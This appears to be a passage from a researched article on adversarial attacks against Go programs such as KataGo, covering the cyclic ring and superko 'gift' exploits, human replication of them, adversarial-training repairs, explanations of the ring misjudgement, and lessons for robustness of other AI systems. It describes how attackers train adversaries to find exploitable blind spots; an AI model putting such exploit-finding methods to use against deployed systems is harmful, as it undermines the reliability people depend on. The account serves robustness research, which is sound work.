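Other professionals have needed larger handicaps, at least in fast games. In *Code Name*, the forum user xela (2026) tallied seven games that professionals played against an AI in April 2026, with five minutes each and then 30 seconds per move. The human lost on time with three stones and won with four. With five stones, humans won one game out of three, and with six they won both. Shin did better with two stones than these results would suggest, but he is the strongest human player and had five hours to think.

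### How much the scores prove

Pelrine could beat a KataGo bot even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Shin received a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won two games out of three. Ordinary skill can't explain the difference, because Shin would easily beat Pelrine.

The comparison is still rough, because the two men faced different versions of KataGo under different conditions, more than three years apart, and neither played many games. Some of the scores reveal little about the player's underlying win rate, as their 95% confidence intervals show. Each interval gives the range of win rates reasonably compatible with a score, assuming the player has the same chance of winning each game.

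| Player | Opponent | Handicap | Exploit used | Wins | 95% interval for win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelrine | JBXKata005 | None | Yes | 14 of 15 | 68% to 99.8% |
| Lee | HanDol | Received two stones | No | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |
| Lee | HanDol | None | No | 0 of 1 | 0% to 97.5% |
| Shin | KataGo | Received two stones | No | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |

Pelrine won 14 of his 15 games against the bot, which is enough to show that he was the favourite. An evenly matched player would win 14 or more only about once in 2,000 such series. His true win rate might have been as low as 70% or as high as 99%, but even 70% would be extraordinary for an amateur against a program that should beat any professional.

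Shin's three games don't show that two stones made him the favourite. A player with a 50% chance of winning each game wins at least two out of three half the time, and a player with a 20% chance does so about once in ten matches. The result is good evidence that Shin can beat KataGo with two stones, but three games are too few to estimate reliably how often he would.

The nine-stone win is more informative than a single game usually is. One win, taken alone, is compatible with a true win rate as low as 2.5%. But anyone who gave a strong program nine stones and played normally would have practically no chance, so even one win needs a special explanation. The game record shows that the human won because the bot lost a huge group it could easily have saved.

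Lee's games against HanDol provide the least evidence about whether AI can be defeated. He lost the only even game, as he expected to, but one game could not have settled whether HanDol was unbeatable on even terms. The argument that Go programs are unbeatable on even terms rests on their long record against professionals.

### Is a program superhuman if an amateur can beat it?

Pelrine's wins started a debate about whether Go programs should be called "superhuman". The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that they should not, because humans can beat them.

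Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times in February 2023 that people had been far too hasty to ascribe superhuman intelligence to machines. In his view, the games exposed a basic flaw in deep learning (the training of large neural networks), which produces systems that understand only the kinds of situation they have encountered before and don't generalise as people do.

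Yet Russell is also a co-author of Wang and colleagues' paper, whose title calls the programs superhuman. The two statements are compatible because the paper uses the word to describe how well the programs play, while Russell was objecting to inferring intelligence from their play. A program can choose better moves than any professional in nearly every game and still lack a general understanding of when a group of stones is in danger.

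The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, also took Pelrine's wins as a sign that such systems handle unfamiliar situations badly. The games partly support this, since anyone who understands why a surrounded group dies can apply the idea to a ring-shaped group, but KataGo often fails to.

But the failure is narrower than a general lack of understanding. KataGo routinely attacks and defends large groups correctly, or it could not beat professionals. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed only by a stone that completed or broke a ring. A few parts of one late layer responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. This suggests that the fault is specific to rings, although the researchers regard the finding as a starting point for further work.

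The usual reply to the LessWrong post is that strength in ordinary games and resistance to exploits are different properties, which Wang and colleagues call average-case and worst-case performance. Shin's match is good evidence for the distinction because, years after the exploit became public, the best player in the world still needed two stones and a large time advantage to have a fair chance in ordinary play.

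One difficulty with this reply is that which games count as ordinary depends on what the opponents know. Many professionals and amateurs used KataGo for study and practice in its first years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness before they found it. KataGo's results against people in those years were therefore superhuman in every sense. If every strong amateur had then learned the cyclic attack, KataGo would have started losing a large share of its games against them. Its average-case performance against humans would have fallen sharply without any change to its network.

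A claim that a program is superhuman needs to specify the opponents. KataGo is superhuman against people who try to win by playing good Go, but the 2023 version was not against people who had studied its weakness. The LessWrong post overreaches only in treating wins by people who had studied the weakness as evidence of how KataGo performs against people who simply play good Go.

The distinction also matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a program. A professional who uses KataGo to review a normal game needs it to judge normal positions well, and the exploit hardly affects that. Someone who bets money on KataGo against any opponent is more exposed, because an opponent can steer the game into positions it misjudges.

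## Attempts to repair the flaw and what they imply for other AI systems

KataGo's developers began repairing the cyclic weakness in mid-December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. This is a mild form of adversarial training, in which a program trains on attacks to learn to resist them. The first positions followed the adversary's strategy. Go players online then found other kinds of ring, and as the developers added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

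The repair stopped the adversary that had prompted it. Wang and colleagues found that the original adversary won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits, and only 119 of 2,050 when KataGo played without search. They then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days against the repaired networks, after which it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

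This adversary wins less than half its games, which does not by itself prove that KataGo is exploitable, but it wins by a trick that an amateur could stop. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, propose a standard that covers such cases. They call a program human-robust if there is no point in its games where an ordinarily skilled human, taking over without hindsight, would consistently turn a loss into a win. None of the programs they tested meets this standard.

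### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Wang's, first examined the repair by KataGo's developers. They attacked a December 2023 network that had trained on cyclic positions for a year, and a stronger network from May 2024.

The team trained a cyclic adversary to attack the December network over several months, switching to KataGo's latest release as they went. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the team suspects this is because KataGo's retraining had left fewer attacks that work. In February 2024 David Wu added positions from this adversary to KataGo's training, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May network.

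The team then trained another adversary, which built larger, oblong rings. It beat the May network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training took only 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing used to train the victim, because it started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. The team stopped while the win rate was still rising. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo take too much computing. The results show no sign of that, since the adversary for the December network had needed 1,098 GPU-days and done worse. Tseng and colleagues attributed the difference to a slow curriculum and bad luck in which variant the earlier adversary found.

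They also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. Most rule sets include the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. Superko forbids the recapture, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. This adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 that the team estimates the network needs to be superhuman. The adversary did much worse once KataGo had more than about 1,024 visits. After Wu added positions from this attack to the training too, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May network.

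Pelrine again tried to copy the attacks by hand, this time against the December 2023 network. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo played without search. He needed more than 20 attempts to make the first of the new cyclic attacks work against KataGo at 512 visits. The one with the larger rings worked on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits. An unaided amateur could therefore still beat KataGo after a year of repair.

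For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started from the June 2022 network and trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In each round, it soon won over 95% of games at 256 visits against that round's adversary, but it rarely reached 100%.

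The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The team also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It used about 5% as much computing as its victim and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. A second new adversary won 91% and 5% at the same visit counts. All of the adversaries captured rings, and their attacks differed mainly in the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. A human who can beat one of them would almost certainly beat them all.

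For the third defence, the team used a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone reaches a point only after many layers. In a transformer, the design behind large language models, every layer can relate any part of the board to any other. The team trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

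At 65,536 visits, the transformer lost 78% of its games to an adversary the team had adapted to it. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Pelrine found the transformer the easiest of these programs to beat by hand.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training compute, as share of victim's |
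|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round KataGo, January 2024 | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
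| Nine-round KataGo, January 2024 | Cyclic, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round KataGo, January 2024 | Cyclic, fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer, January 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The last share is so high because the transformer had little training. Training it took 563 GPU-days, and adapting the original adversary to it took 409.

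The defences did make KataGo harder to exploit. The original adversary had beaten the unrepaired KataGo in 72% of games at 10 million visits, and no later adversary has achieved a comparable result against a repaired network. The failure of both fresh adversaries at 4,096 visits is also encouraging, but it may not mean much, because training against the original KataGo had made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before the adversary abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary's results show that such strategies still existed against the nine-round version.

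Training KataGo to resist any fixed attack also took little compute. Over the nine rounds, the team spent 282 GPU-days on training KataGo and 5,114 on training adversaries, 18 times as much. In the fourth round, KataGo needed 8 GPU-days to learn to resist an adversary that had taken 273 to train in the round before. By this measure defending is easier than attacking, but a defender has to stop attacks that nobody has found yet, while an attacker needs only one that works. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust by training on enough different attacks, if researchers could produce them with less compute.

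### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu proposed an explanation in February 2023, in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a chain of stones is in danger, the network has to count the chain's liberties. A simple way for a convolutional network to do this is to pass running totals from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from its neighbour to the east, the network passes a total of four to the west.

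This method works on a chain that branches but never closes. On a ring, the totals can travel all the way round and count the same liberties two or three times, so the ring looks much safer than it is. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings in real danger arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training would hardly ever penalise the simpler method. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

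He had some evidence for it. When he edited a misjudged position to break the ring, the error went away, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. KataGo also handled similar life-and-death problems correctly when there was no large ring. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training and breaking a ring had much the same effect on the few parts of the network, in layer 26, that respond to rings. None of this shows that the network double-counts liberties.

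Wu had said that he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. The transformer built by Tseng and colleagues has no convolutional layers in the main part of its network, and it still misjudges rings. On an 11-by-11 board with a ring that Black was winning, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7%. So convolution is not necessary for the weakness, although a transformer could in principle learn the same faulty way of counting.

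Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, though they allow that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally. A program that only plays opponents that share its habits may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that neither side ever tests.

However, another team's results suggest that the weakness can arise without self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. One network was purely convolutional, and the other interleaved transformer layers with convolutional ones. They tested both on 24 games in which the adversary had captured a ring of stones from KataGo.

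Each network predicted who would own the stones at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. Answering 0 for every stone, which favors neither player, would give a mean squared error of 1. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, so it confidently predicted the wrong owner for most rings, even though it had learned from human games. The hybrid's error was much lower, at 1.07, but still no better than answering 0 every time.

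Large, endangered rings are rare in both self-play and human games. Wu wrote that one turns up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the news. Scarcity of examples therefore seems a better explanation than self-play as such, though self-play makes the scarcity worse by never seeking out the missing positions. Wu also emphasised scarcity in his 2024 reply to *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work on defences. Fights around a ring vary so much (in the ring's size, its eyes and the liberties of every nearby group) that a few examples don't cover them, and the network carries over too little from ordinary fights. This would explain why each repair held only against the variant it trained on.

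The gift attack fits the same account. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule, although the rule is one of its inputs. He estimates that the superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape the attack uses occurs fairly often in real games and is usually harmless there, so the network has apparently learned to treat it as harmless in every case.

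Ju and colleagues also had their networks play on from the 24 positions against the original adversary, 30 games each. The adversary's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid. The hybrid also played better in ordinary games, so it may well be a better design. But the adversary never trained against the hybrid, and the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well until an adversary could adapt to them.

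### KataGo since May 2024

KataGo has changed a great deal since these tests. According to the update log of KataGo's training project, a larger and stronger type of network first appeared in May 2024, and still stronger ones followed in March and April 2026. Later in 2026 KataGo released transformer networks of its own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to analyse players' games, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights but does not mention rings.

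Nobody appears to have published a test of the cyclic attack on any of these networks, so it is not known whether the attack still beats the KataGo of 2026. The new networks have learned from far more games than the old ones, but every network up to May 2024 lost to a newly trained adversary, and the 2024 transformer shows that changing the architecture does not necessarily help. A new adversary would probably still win a substantial share of games at moderate search, but the old results are too uneven to predict what would happen at the deep search used in serious matches.

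### From Go to other AI systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that if these defences fail in Go, robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. Defence should be easier in Go, where programs are far stronger than any human and an attacker can only choose legal moves. Because the game is already a contest, training a program to win should also train it to resist attack. Researchers also had a known attack to start from, which a human can explain to a novice.

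This argument holds only if Go is the easier case in every way that matters, and it may not be. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable and call for tests in other games. Go depends heavily on exact facts about large groups of stones, and one misjudgement can lose forty stones at once. Other training methods may also be safer. Both teams point to training against a population of opponents or aiming directly at an equilibrium, as researchers have done in poker and Stratego.

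Go's supposed advantage of having no trade-off between strength and robustness is also weaker in practice than in theory, where a perfect player would have both. KataGo's developers kept the share of cyclic positions small to protect its ordinary play. The nine-round version, which trained on many more attacks, lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, though it was still clearly superhuman. A commercial developer might be less willing to accept such a drop in strength.

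The attackers could also query a fixed victim as often as they liked. The operator of an online service could limit queries, watch for someone probing the same weakness thousands of times, or update the system in response. Tseng and colleagues suggest the last of these. Such defences would help least against people who learn an attack elsewhere, as the players who beat FineArt did.

The compute needed for an attack is harder to generalise to other AI systems. Five per cent of the nine-round KataGo's training compute is about 1,400 GPU-days, which a small research group can obtain, but most attackers could not obtain five per cent of the compute used to train a leading language model. However, nothing suggests that attacking a different kind of system would take the same share, and some weaknesses can be exploited without training an adversary.

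Researchers have begun to look for such weaknesses in other systems with methods that need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches for a varied collection of situations that a program handles badly, without training an adversary. Tseng and colleagues say adversarial training lacks something close to this variety. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses an adversary that plays only legal moves to test models that generate a game's moves one after another, as a language model generates words. One version of the adversary picks whichever move makes an illegal reply most likely.

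Go is most useful as evidence that greater ability alone may not stop AI systems from failing on inputs designed to mislead them. Language models and image classifiers also fail on such inputs. Their limited ability could explain this, but KataGo was already far better than any human at Go and still had the weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer and a comparable convolutional network both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger through self-play. That result concerns one weakness in programs trained in one way, so it can't show whether more capable language models are harder to mislead than weaker ones. Researchers have to measure that on the language models themselves.

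How robust a system appears depends heavily on which attacks it is tested against. The two attacks that KataGo's May 2024 network had trained against won 3% and 0% of games against it, while an adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained afterwards won 75%. Had they tested only the first two attacks, they could have declared KataGo repaired.
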